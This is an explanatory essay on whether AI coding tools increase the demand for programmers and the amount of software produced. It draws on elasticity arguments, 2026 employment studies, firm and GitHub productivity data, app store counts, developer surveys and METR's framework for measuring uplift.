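An error in the price index also distorts the figures for output, because statisticians calculate real spending by dividing dollars spent by the index. Fleming's index raises the growth of real software spending between 2002 and 2020 from 9.7 to 16.2 per cent a year. A faster fall in prices also lowers the apparent elasticity. Real growth of 10.5 per cent a year with prices falling by 1.6 per cent means that spending in dollars grew by about 8.7 per cent. If prices had instead fallen by 7.6 per cent a year throughout,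 the same spending in dollars would imply real growth of almost 18 per cent and an elasticity of little more than 2.

Spending in dollars is more informative because it does not depend on the index. When a price falls and nothing else changes, total spending rises only if the elasticity is above 1. But in those 20 years, smartphones and cloud computing also gave firms new reasons to buy software, regardless of its price. The rise in spending is therefore consistent with elastic demand, but we can't calculate the elasticity from it.

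### Do firms lack programmers or ideas?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect demand to stay healthy. They contrast software with food. People eat roughly the same number of calories however cheap food becomes, so farms needed far fewer workers once they mechanised, whereas the amount of software has grown a millionfold. They see no sign of a limit, and point to the one-off utilities that people now make with AI because these have become cheap enough.

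They also argue that AI is a poor substitute for engineers because someone still has to understand the system well enough to decide what to build, check the result and take responsibility for it. They expect engineers to move on to harder decisions as AI takes over routine ones, because a company gains no advantage from a decision that its competitors can also hand to AI. Even if AI became reliable enough to work without supervision, laws and professional norms could still require a person to be accountable. This last point depends on customers and lawmakers continuing to insist on human responsibility.

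These two arguments are in some tension. If deciding and delivering still take most of the effort, finished software does not become much cheaper, so there is less new demand to create jobs. In the earlier example, coding was 40 per cent of a project's labour and became four times faster, which cut labour per project by only 30 per cent. Total programming work would then fall by about 16 per cent if the elasticity of demand were 0.5 and rise by about 20 per cent if it were 1.5. The human bottleneck therefore makes both mass layoffs and a hiring boom less likely.

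Schmidt, who coaches technology executives, thinks that most companies are short of good ideas rather than programmers. In Bessen's terms, such a company's demand is inelastic, because it has few uses for software that are worth less than the old price but more than the new one. Schmidt also thinks efficiency is rising faster than demand, and gives the example of a freelancer who runs six projects at once. The example shows how much one person can now produce, but it is also evidence of demand, because somebody wanted all six projects. Neither Schmidt nor Narayanan and Kapoor measure how many worthwhile projects companies have waiting.

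Schmidt also doesn't expect people who build their own tools to create jobs for programmers. He argues that more steam engines meant more jobs because the engines needed operators, but a restaurant owner with an AI agent doesn't need one. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that enthusiasts made similar predictions about the programming languages FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL, and ordinary users still did not replace programmers. They think that syntax was never the main barrier, and that amateurs lack the judgement to build something they can be accountable for. This argument seems more convincing for a hospital's records than for Schmidt's newsletter tool, where a mistake would mostly inconvenience only him. Amateurs could therefore write a large share of new programs while professionals keep most of the work on systems that other people rely on.

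### Do buyers wait for lower prices?

Elasticity doesn't account for what buyers expect the price to be next year. Beck asks why anyone would pay for a program today if it will cost much less tomorrow. Economists worry about the same behavior in general deflation, when buyers postpone purchases, so sales fall and prices fall further.

Suppose a program costs £50,000 now and will cost £25,000 in a year. Waiting saves £25,000 but gives up a year of use. A firm that would gain £40,000 a year from the program should build it immediately, and one that would gain £10,000 should wait. The projects most worth postponing are those of modest value, which are also the ones a price cut has only just made worthwhile. Sales during a rapid fall in prices may therefore understate how much software people will eventually want.

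Beck doubts that the incentive to wait for lower prices will outweigh the incentive to build now. He argues that programming is getting cheaper because of real gains in productivity, whereas a typical deflation comes from weak demand, and that people try things immediately when an experiment costs almost nothing. His argument is stronger for small programs, since postponing a £50 prototype can save at most £50, than for large systems, where waiting could still save a substantial amount. Beck has no data on how often firms postpone projects, and he declines to predict whether there will be more programmers or fewer.

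### When cheap software undermines shared software

Programmers build new software largely out of existing software, so a fall in the cost of writing it can lead to further falls. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) models this for open-source packages, which developers share for anyone to use and build on. Vibe coding here means having an AI agent assemble a program, often from packages that the user never looks at.

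In the model, developers combine their own labour with existing packages, which have a weight of one third in production. A 10 per cent improvement in packages therefore cuts the cost of new software by about 3 per cent. Lower costs attract more developers, and the best of their projects improve the shared stock of packages, which lowers costs again.

If only professional developers use AI, they start more projects and the average quality of shared packages rises. Even in this favourable case, the number of shared packages stays the same, because stronger competition leads developers to keep weaker projects private.

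The result changes when users adopt AI too. Many open-source authors benefit from attention, for example when someone reading the documentation buys a paid version or hires them as a consultant. A user whose AI agent fetches the package never visits the documentation. Koren and colleagues consider a case in which 70 per cent of use goes through AI. The cost of building new software falls by 12 per cent, but an author who depends on direct users loses 70 per cent of the reward per user. The flow of new projects would hold up only if that loss were no more than about 11 per cent. In the long run there are 70 per cent fewer shared packages, and users are worse off even though AI makes each package easier to use.

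The paper's most striking evidence comes from Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for designing web pages. Downloads rose, but its creator said that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40 per cent since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80 per cent. Tailwind is only one company, and projects funded by grants or enterprise contracts are less exposed to such losses. Koren and colleagues propose that AI companies pay software authors for each use, but in their example a user who goes through AI would have to bring in at least 84 per cent as much revenue as a direct user.

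The model also holds the number of users fixed, which excludes much of the demand expansion that cheaper software might bring. With 70 per cent of use going through AI, total use would have to more than triple for package authors to keep as many direct users as before. If use grows less than that and authors find no other income, programmers will have fewer packages to build on. Each program would then take more labour, but fewer programs would be worth writing at the higher cost.

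### The job figures for 2026

The broadest figures on American programmers come from *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), in which Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto used a monthly household survey to follow occupations where programming is an important skill. Employment in these jobs was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

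Crane and Soto checked whether programmers simply worked in industries that were doing badly. They calculated how programmer employment would have changed if programmers had remained a constant share of each industry's workforce. Actual employment grew more slowly than that, so something seems to have affected programmers in particular. The timing suggests AI, although the method can't rule out another cause at the same time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has also lowered its projected growth for developers, quality analysts and testers, from 15 per cent between 2024 and 2034 to 10 per cent between 2025 and 2035.

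Young workers have fared worse. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined payroll records for several million Americans. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. Their employment in exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. More experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap among young workers came mainly from reduced hiring rather than from more departures.

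These exposed occupations include customer service and other office work as well as programming, and the gap remains when computer occupations are left out. The gap is therefore evidence more about young workers and AI in general than about the demand for software. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused it. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys.

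*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with earlier summers or with older graduates. The number of graduates getting programming jobs could still have fallen, since those who fail to get one may take another kind of work and not be counted as unemployed.

These figures are not enough to estimate the elasticity of demand for software. A shortfall of three percentage points a year for a little over three years would leave programming employment about 10 per cent lower than it otherwise would have been. If AI caused the whole shortfall by cutting the labour needed for finished software by 25 per cent (k of about 1.33), the elasticity would be about 0.6. If AI had made programmers four times as productive, the same shortfall would imply an elasticity of about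 0.9. If AI had not yet reduced the cost of finished software at all, the shortfall would have some other cause and could not be used to estimate the elasticity.

Employment can also fall before any software gets cheaper, if employers cut jobs early. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21 per cent had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2 per cent had made large cuts because of AI they had put in place. Crane and Soto expect demand to respond more in the long run, once businesses have had time to develop new products, so jobs could fall at first and recover later.

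The mix of jobs can change for reasons unrelated to total demand. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) separates AI's effect on a firm's overall productivity from its effect on the tasks each type of worker does. A software company could win more customers and still hire fewer beginners because AI had taken over their usual tasks. Estimating the elasticity of demand would require measuring how much the cost of finished software fell and how much more software people produced as a result.

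## Are AI coding tools producing more software?

AI coding tools have greatly increased how much code people write, and developers are publishing more new software. But established firms have not delivered measurably more finished work since adopting the tools. Much of the visible growth comes from people with little programming experience, and most of the new apps attract few users.

Code goes through several stages before it becomes finished software. Programmers save their changes in small bundles called commits. When some commits are ready, they open a pull request so that colleagues can check the changes before they are added to the project's main code. A repository holds the code of one project, and a release is a numbered version that users can install. Many programmers do all of this on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Pass-through is the part of a gain in coding speed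 that carries through to releases.

### More code at 718 firms

The best evidence on established firms comes from Chen and Stratton, two Harvard economists. They used data from Jellyfish, a company whose software helps managers track engineering teams. The data cover about 300 million work events by roughly 700,000 workers between January 2021 and March 2026. These events include code changes, assigned tasks, meetings and the use of AI tools, so Chen and Stratton could follow work from the first line of code to the finished task.

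A firm's output may grow for reasons other than AI, so simply comparing each firm before and after adoption would be misleading. Because firms adopted the tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare the change in output at firms that had adopted AI with the change over the same period at firms that had not yet done so, or never did. If output rose by 8 per cent at the adopters and 5 per cent at the others, they would attribute the extra 3 points to AI.

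That is only correct if both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of adoption is partly accidental. Before buying such a tool, a firm usually gathers information, gets security and legal approval, and runs a small pilot. The time this takes varies widely, for reasons that seem to have little to do with growth. A struggling firm might still put off the purchase, and this kind of comparison can't completely rule that out.

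In an earlier post about the Jellyfish data, Chen and Stratton counted a firm as an adopter from the date it began using a business licence for GitHub Copilot or Cursor. Some of the firm's programmers may hardly use the tool, so the firm's average gain will be smaller than that of its heaviest users.

AI assistants, which suggest code or answer questions in a chat window, had small effects. Lines of code rose by 12 per cent, commits by 9 per cent and pull requests by 5 per cent, but only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Coding agents had larger effects. Lines of code rose by 30 per cent, commits by 20 per cent and pull requests by 23 per cent, and all three increases were statistically significant.

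To measure finished work, Chen and Stratton counted the tasks ("issues") and projects ("epics") that firms completed in their planning software. An issue counts as complete once its code is in use. An epic is a whole feature or a larger piece of work. Completed issues and epics both rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the rise was too small to distinguish from no change. Chen and Stratton can rule out an increase of more than 12 per cent.

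This result still allows for a useful gain. Suppose again that coding takes 40 per cent of a project's labour. If agents let programmers write code 30 per cent faster and nothing else changes, labour per project falls by about 9 per cent, and the same staff can finish about 10 per cent more projects. Chen and Stratton's data are consistent with a gain of that size or with no gain, but not with finished software growing as fast as code.

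Firms might also have used the extra speed to make each task bigger, so that the amount of software grew while the number of completed tasks stayed level. To check, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue. If issues had become larger or more complex, the predicted times should have risen, but the average did not change. This is good evidence that tasks did not generally get bigger, though the predictions could miss extra testing or polish that programmers did without recording it in the issue.

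### The review bottleneck

Much of the additional code stalled in review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and programmers had to revise a larger share of their changes. An agent can write a long change in minutes, but a colleague still has to understand it before approving it.

Suppose a team's programmers submit 90 pull requests a week and its reviewers can handle 100. Agents raise submissions by 23 per cent, to about 111. The team can still merge at most 100, so output rises by 11 per cent and a queue builds up. If the new changes also need more comments and a second round of review, the reviewers may get through only 90 a week. The team then delivers no more than before, although its programmers are submitting more code.

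In Chen and Stratton's model, AI changes both the quantity and quality of code that reaches reviewers, so a fall in quality can create a bottleneck even when quantity rises only modestly. The team could move programmers from writing to reviewing, but those programmers would then write less.

The firms do not seem to have used the gain to employ fewer people either. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment after firms adopted agents. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9 per cent in total staff and 13.8 per cent in engineering staff. The second limit is loose, since a firm with 100 engineers could have lost 13 and still been within it.

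These results are weak evidence about whether firms' demand for software is elastic, because the cost of finished software probably fell far less at these firms than the speed of coding agents suggests. A firm may have hundreds of worthwhile projects waiting but be unable to start them because its reviewers are busy.

### From lines of code to releases

The gain shrinks in a similar way among individual developers. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub users who adopted AI tools between 2022 and 2026. It matched each adopter with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Developers from the same year would have been a worse comparison because many of them were probably using AI privately.

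The table gives the average increase between 21 and 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete tools suggest code as the developer types, while interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Repositories worked on | 14% | 26% |
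| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues also studied autonomous agents, which take a task and return a finished pull request. Developers who used all three kinds of tool made about 180 per cent more commits than they would have without AI, worked on 50 per cent more projects and published 30 per cent more releases. Autonomous agents contribute nothing to the figure for releases because they could not publish them.

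The 20 per cent rise in releases from interactive agents depends heavily on one product. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code published 29 per cent more releases, while releases by users of OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's own interactive agent barely changed. Claude Code may be a better tool, or it may attract more skilled developers, and the data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

People may also adopt a new tool just as they are starting a busy period. To gauge this effect, Demirer and colleagues looked at two products without AI. Developers who bought a paid GitHub subscription made more commits for a few weeks and then returned to normal. Those who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software so that it runs on different computers, were still making 23 per cent more commits months later. Even if busy periods caused all of that 23 per cent rise, a similar effect would explain only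 a fraction of the 109 per cent rise with interactive agents.

The 741 per cent increase in lines of code is harder to interpret. Agents tend to write longer code than people do, so some of the increase is wordiness. The increase is also far above Chen and Stratton's 30 per cent, partly because Demirer and colleagues counted only people who used the tools, whereas a firm's average includes employees who didn't.

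To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues used a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. They estimated that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. (This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, production would need the two in fixed proportions.) If the supply from the previous stage grows by a factor of x and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

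(0.75 × x⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. According to the formula, the number of files changed should then grow by 54 per cent. Demirer and colleagues measured 51 per cent. Repeating the calculation for each later stage gives 9 per cent more releases, compared with a measured 10 per cent.

If x grows without limit, the formula gives at most 59 per cent more files and still about 9 per cent more releases. In this model, autocomplete had already provided nearly all the benefit of faster code-writing alone. Interactive agents did better because they also helped with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised, and it assumes that every stage works in the same way. But if it is roughly right, further growth in releases depends on AI taking over more of the later stages.

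Firms could also reorganise the work that people still do. Demirer, interviewed by Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity*, recommended smaller teams and more effort on merging, releasing and maintaining software.

### Does the extra speed last?

Writing code quickly may slow developers down later if the code is hard to change. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source repositories whose developers had started using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Most of these projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. The study identified them from the configuration files that some Cursor users add to their code, and compared them with 1,380 similar projects without such files.

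In the first month after adopting Cursor, the projects added three to five times as much code as they otherwise would have, but the gain had disappeared after two months. The changes to the code itself lasted longer. Over the whole period after adoption, warnings from an automated code checker were 30 per cent higher, and complexity, a measure of how hard code is to understand, was 42 per cent higher.

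A larger program contains more warnings and more complexity, and most of the increase in both came from the growth in code. But projects that used Cursor still had code about 9 per cent more complex than projects of similar size and activity that didn't.

He and colleagues suggest that complicated code slowed later work, but their estimates imply that this was only part of the reason. Complexity would have had to rise roughly threefold, or warnings fivefold, to cancel the benefit of Cursor. The researchers suspect that many developers also got frustrated with the tool and stopped using it. Projects continued to add code faster in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings. The study's results may therefore reflect people giving up on an early agent as much as the effects of using one steadily.

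This would help reconcile it with Demirer and colleagues' finding that developers were still making more than twice as many commits 30 weeks after adopting an interactive agent. Demirer and colleagues also tracked developers, whereas the other study tracked projects. When a developer finishes early and starts a second project, their total goes up but the first project's does not. Demirer and colleagues did find that adopters worked on more repositories.

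The agents also improved. Among early users of Claude Code, the gain in commits rose sharply after Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4.5 model in late 2025. The Cursor data end in August 2025, so they don't cover the tools that developers use now.

Complexity may matter less if agents do most of the maintenance. He and colleagues point out that the complexity measures were designed for code written by people and may not suit code that machines write and check. They also expect firms with compulsory reviews and dedicated testers to catch more problems early. But this protection takes reviewers' time, which Chen and Stratton found to be the bottleneck.

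### The missing flood of apps

In *Where's the Shovelware?*, published in September 2025, the programmer Mike Judge argued that if AI really made developers far more productive, the world should be full of new software. Shovelware is cheap software that companies turn out in bulk. Judge (2025) expected new games, websites and phone apps of every kind, including "10,000 Tetris clones on Steam", the online game store, but he could not find the increase.

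Judge had been an enthusiastic user of AI and thought it made him about 25 per cent faster. He began to doubt this after reading about an experiment by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which experienced developers believed that AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. He then timed his own work with and without AI, but the differences were too small and irregular to be statistically significant.

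In *I've got your shovelware right here*, Searls (2025) replied that much of Judge's data stopped around March or April 2025, just as the tools were becoming useful. Later counts support this objection. In *The Vibe Coding Effect?*, Tilley (2026) reported estimates by the research firm Sensor Tower that the number of new apps in Apple's App Store fell by 48 per cent between 2016 and 2024, then grew by 30 per cent in 2025, to nearly 600,000. The first quarter of 2026 had 235,800 new apps, 84 per cent more than a year earlier.

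The increase then accelerated. Sensor Tower counted about 560,000 new apps in the first half of 2026 (Sellers, 2026, *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%*), twice as many as in the same months of 2025. This implies about 324,000 in the second quarter. TechSpot (2026) reported that the store was on course for more than a million new apps in 2026. The previous record was 890,000, in 2016.

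A second data firm, Appfigures, also found a large rise, though neither firm's numbers are exact. Its *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025) estimated that there were 557,000 new apps in 2025, up 24 per cent. Appfigures estimated growth of 60 per cent for the first quarter of 2026, according to MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026), well below Sensor Tower's 84 per cent.

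Other stores grew less evenly. Demirer and colleagues found that new extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000 by spring 2026. New apps in Google's Play Store fell from over 120,000 a month in 2020 to 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

### Counting activity on GitHub

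Activity on GitHub has grown even more. *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's annual review, reports record numbers of commits and uploads. Developers merged 1.3 billion pull requests in the year to 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026). That averages about 108 million a month, compared with the 43 million a month GitHub reported for 2025, as quoted in It's FOSS's *GitHub's 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends*.

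Agents started 110 million pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, about six times as many as in March. Their share of all pull requests rose from 17 per cent to more than 40 per cent. That would mean pull requests started by people also increased, from around 90 million to perhaps 160 million, so agents did not simply take over a fixed amount of work. Some of those people probably used AI too.

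It's FOSS reported that GitHub users also created a record number of new repositories in 2025, more than 121 million. Demirer and colleagues found that new public repositories and merged pull requests both grew roughly linearly from 2019 to 2024, then rose above that trend from early 2025. Pull requests accelerated more than repositories, as they did among individual users of AI tools.

An earlier study, cited by He and colleagues, compared shared packages in two programming languages, Python and R, after GitHub Copilot became available. New releases of Python packages rose by about 18 per cent relative to R packages. But the researchers did not know which developers had used Copilot, and a release is often an update to an existing package.

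These totals are hard to compare because GitHub can count activity in several ways. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU cores* reports that monthly commits rose sixfold in a year to 7.4 billion, which implies about 1.2 billion a month in 2025. It's FOSS reported nearly 100 million commits for August 2025. The two sources presumably count different sets of commits, so dividing 7.4 billion by 100 million would greatly exaggerate the growth.

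### Did the flood show that Judge was wrong?

Judge was wrong to infer from the lack of a surge in new apps that AI had done little for programmers. Judge assumed that published software would grow about as fast as coding speed, but most of the gain is lost before release. Autocomplete raised releases by about 10 per cent among the people who used it. Averaged over all developers, including those who didn't use it, that increase would have been barely noticeable in the App Store while the number of new apps was still falling.

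TechSpot reported that people with little or no coding experience were driving most of the rise in apps since then, using services such as Replit and Bolt.new to build apps from written instructions. Many of them would otherwise have published nothing, so the rise does not prove that experienced developers have become much more productive.

Some of the rise may have causes other than AI. Appfigures also credited proven ways of making money from apps and new ways for them to spread online. The number of new apps on the App Store roughly halved between 2016 and 2024, although programming was not getting harder, so other influences on the number of apps must be strong. Still, AI is most likely the main cause, because the recent rise began as coding agents spread and appeared in several stores at once.

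### What the counts miss

A count of new apps includes many that almost nobody uses. The number of new apps doubled in the first half of 2026, but App Store downloads grew by only 2 per cent (Mendes, 2026, *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*). Demirer and colleagues measured the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months. This total did not rise for iPhone apps, Android apps or Chrome extensions, even though there were more of them. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent.

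The additional apps may be poor, or they may be good but hard to find, since users' attention and the space in search results don't grow with the number of apps. Demirer and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

They concluded that the new apps were not a better match for users' tastes, because if they were, more of them should have found at least a modest audience. This seems too strong, since a teacher's app for one class of 30 pupils might suit them perfectly and never get ten ratings. The flat totals show that AI has not yet produced a wave of popular new apps, but they are a poor guide to software made for only a few people.

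These counts leave out software that never goes into an app store, such as a clerk's script for cleaning up spreadsheets or a company's internal dashboard. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that their data omit internal business software. Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers for *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, and 37 per cent of answers described work that had previously been out of reach. Much of that work would never appear as a new app.

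Repository counts can overstate how much software is being produced, because they include abandoned experiments, homework and copies of the same idea. An agent may also create a new repository for something that a person would have added to an existing one. The number of commits could also rise without more software being written if developers split their work into smaller pieces, but Demirer and colleagues found that the average commit did not get shorter after developers adopted AI.

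### Why firms and app stores can show different results

AI reduced the cost of software by very different amounts for different people. For an established firm, the earlier calculation suggests that labour per project may have fallen by about 9 per cent. A football coach who can't program might previously have had to pay someone £10,000 to build an app for planning training sessions. If the app is worth £500 to the coach, it isn't worth building at that price, but it is if an AI service lets the coach make it in a weekend for £50. With an elasticity of 1 in both cases, the firm's fall in cost would raise its output by about 10 per cent, while a fall from £10,000 to £50 would multiply output by 200.

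The coach can also skip most of the stages that slow the firm down, because a mistake in the app would do little harm, as with Schmidt's newsletter tool. Review is a bottleneck mainly for software that many people rely on, and programmers at established firms spend most of their time on such software.

Demirer and colleagues found that, among users of interactive agents, the least active quarter of developers increased their commits by 217 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for the most active quarter. The most active developers still added far more commits because they had been making many more to begin with. They gained almost 13 a week on top of about 21, while the least active gained less than one on top of 0.4.

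Counting new apps in an app store gives more weight to beginners than to engineers at established firms. If a bank's thousand engineers double their output but only improve its existing app, they add nothing to the count, while a thousand beginners who each publish one simple app add a thousand. New apps can therefore boom while the output of established firms hardly changes, and a boom inside those firms would not show up in the count.

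The difference may narrow as firms adapt. Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026, just before the sixfold rise in pull requests that agents started. If people still have to check all that code, review queues will get longer. Firms that can safely hand part of the checking to AI could deliver more, and only then would it become clear how much more software they want.

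## What extra work gets done, and how much is it worth?

People spend much of the time AI saves on jobs they used to put off, such as building small tools, tidying code, writing more tests and trying out more ideas. Most of these jobs are worth the little time they now take, but not the time they would take by hand. So people who say AI lets them work three times as fast tend to say they produce only one and a half to two times as much value.

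### What people say they can now do

*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports on an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers. On average, they estimated that 27 per cent of the work they did with Claude, the company's AI model, would not have been done without it. They used Claude in 59 per cent of their work, so the extra work came to about 16 per cent of all their work.

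The new work included documentation, tests, interactive dashboards for exploring data, and exploratory projects that would have taken too long by hand. Staff also fixed more "papercuts", small annoyances such as badly organised code. These fixes made up 8.6 per cent of the tasks they gave to Claude Code. One researcher ran many copies of Claude at once, each trying a different approach to the same problem.

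Anthropic also asked people how Claude affected the time they spent on each kind of task and how much they produced. For almost every kind, they spent slightly less time and produced considerably more. Someone might spend nine hours a week on debugging instead of ten, for example, but fix many more bugs. This is closer to a fixed-time speedup than a fixed-size one. Some people spent more time, either because they had to clean up Claude's code or because they persisted with problems they would once have abandoned.

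The figure of 27 per cent is approximate. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered five answers, each covering a range of 20 percentage points. If Anthropic averaged the midpoints of those ranges, the true figure could be anywhere from 17 to 37 per cent, even if everyone answered accurately. Anthropic also asked for respondents' names, which may have discouraged criticism of the company's product. About half the responses came from open invitations on internal message channels, where enthusiasts were probably more likely to reply.

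In August 2026, Choudhuri and colleagues asked developers at Microsoft whether AI let them do anything at work that they couldn't do before. In 45 per cent of answers, developers described familiar work that they now did faster. Another 36.9 per cent described work they previously couldn't do, and 12.4 per cent described new work that exists because of AI, such as directing agents and writing instructions for them. The rest named no specific task.

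The work had been out of reach for one of two reasons. In 24.2 per cent of answers, developers had lacked the skill, knowledge or capacity to do it, as when a back-end engineer started building user interfaces. In another 12.7 per cent, they could have done the work but had never found it worth the effort. One developer now took hours to add features that the team had put off because they would have taken weeks or months.

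These two groups of tasks probably differ in value. A developer who never wrote a script that would have taken a week presumably thought it was worth less than a week's work. A back-end engineer who never built an interface may have wanted one badly but had to wait for a specialist. But if the specialist would eventually have built it, the company gets the interface sooner without getting more software overall.

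The Microsoft percentages are shares of answers rather than of working time, so they can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 27 per cent. Only 355 of the 4,000 developers invited responded, and they may have had stronger views about AI than their colleagues. Both surveys also rely on people's guesses about what they would have done without AI.

### Where the saved time goes

For *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months observing an American technology company with about 200 employees and conducted more than 40 interviews. The company paid for AI tools but did not require anyone to use them. Even so, employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more of the day. They sent prompts at lunch and in meetings, and kept several tasks going at once.

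Some of the extra work created more work for other people. Product managers and designers began writing code, and engineers then had to review and correct it, and coach the colleagues who wrote it. The engineers often did this informally, in chat messages or at someone's desk, so a count of completed tasks could easily miss it.

Ye said in an interview for the university that employees found working with AI exciting in the moment. When they reflected on their work as a whole, some described feeling busier and more stretched. The study covers one company and has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of AI from other changes there or show how common the pattern is.

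*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) surveyed workers and found that those who saved more time with AI did not generally report larger gains in output (the correlation was 0.008). Workers mostly used the saved time for leisure at work or for other tasks. Average output may still have risen, since the correlation shows only that time savings are a poor guide to who produced more.

The difference may depend on the job. An engineer with a long backlog always has something else to do, but a clerk who processes the day's orders early may have to wait for tomorrow's.

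### Three ways to measure a speedup

The surveys describe the extra work but do not put a value on it. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, worked out for METR how much one can infer about value from measurements of time. They compare the tasks a person did before AI (the old tasks) with the tasks the same person chooses once AI is available (the new tasks). They then define three kinds of uplift:

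- Uplift on old tasks is how many times faster the person could do the old tasks with AI.
- Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer the new tasks would take without AI.
- Uplift in value is how many times more valuable the person's total output is with AI than without it.

If b is the number of hours a task takes before AI, a is the number it takes with AI, and Σ means adding up over all tasks, then

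uplift on old tasks = Σ(b × old quantity) ÷ Σ(a × old quantity)

uplift on new tasks = Σ(b × new quantity) ÷ Σ(a × new quantity).

Cunningham and Whitfill proved that, under certain assumptions,

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks.

METR illustrates this with an engineer who writes documents and pull requests. A document takes an hour with or without AI, while a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The value of the engineer's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, so the engineer always does best by dividing the time equally between the two. The table shows the result for a 40-hour week.

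| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per document | 1 | 1 |
| Hours per pull request | 5 | 1 |
| Documents written | 20 | 20 |
| Pull requests written | 4 | 20 |
| Value | √80 = 8.94 | √400 = 20 |

With AI, the old tasks would take 24 hours (20 for the documents and 4 for the pull requests) instead of the 40 they take without it, so the uplift on old tasks is 40 ÷ 24 = 1.67. The new tasks take 40 hours with AI and would take 120 without it (20 for the documents and 100 for the pull requests), so the uplift on new tasks is 120 ÷ 40 = 3. Value rises from 8.94 to 20, a factor of 2.24.

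The uplift on old tasks is a lower limit on the gain in value because the engineer can change the mix of tasks. With AI, the engineer could do 67 per cent more of every task in the same 40 hours, which would be worth 67 per cent more. The engineer will choose a different mix only if it is worth more than that, so value must rise by at least 67 per cent.

The engineer's choice of work before AI implies that value can't have more than tripled. In 40 hours without AI, the engineer could have done a third of the new tasks, about 6.7 documents and 6.7 pull requests, for a third of the value. The engineer instead chose 20 documents and 4 pull requests because they were worth more, so the old work was worth at least a third as much as the new work.

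The proof assumes that the person has a fixed number of hours, knows how long each task takes, and chooses the most valuable mix. It also assumes that AI makes no task slower, and that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. Konüs derived these inequalities for the cost of living in 1924. The estimated value of a fall in prices depends on whether it is calculated from what a shopper bought before the fall or after it, because people buy more of what has become cheaper.

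The two limits are closer together when AI changes the time tasks take by a smaller amount. If a pull request takes half an hour instead of one hour, the three uplifts in the engineer's case are 33, 41 and 50 per cent.

How easily one task can replace another determines where the gain in value falls between the limits. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026), an earlier draft of the argument, calculates the gain for someone who uses AI and now spends 10 per cent of their time on tasks it makes five times faster. The uplift on new tasks is 40 per cent. If the person needs all tasks in fixed proportions, value also rises by 40 per cent. If tasks can replace one another fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 2, value rises by only 8.7 per cent.

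The same working week with AI can follow from very different ways of dividing time before AI. With fixed proportions, the sped-up tasks must have taken about 36 per cent of the person's time before AI, so making them faster freed many hours. With an elasticity of 2, they took only about 2 per cent, and the person moved into them because they had become quicker to do. Someone who sees only the week with AI can't tell which happened.

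### Cadillac tasks

A Cadillac task is one that a person does only because AI has made it quick, and that is worth far less than the time it would once have taken. The name comes from Cunningham, who compares AI to a change that makes luxury Cadillacs as cheap as Toyotas, rather than one that makes all cars cheaper. A Toyota driver who switches to a Cadillac gets a better car, but the improvement is worth less to them than the old price difference, which they were unwilling to pay.

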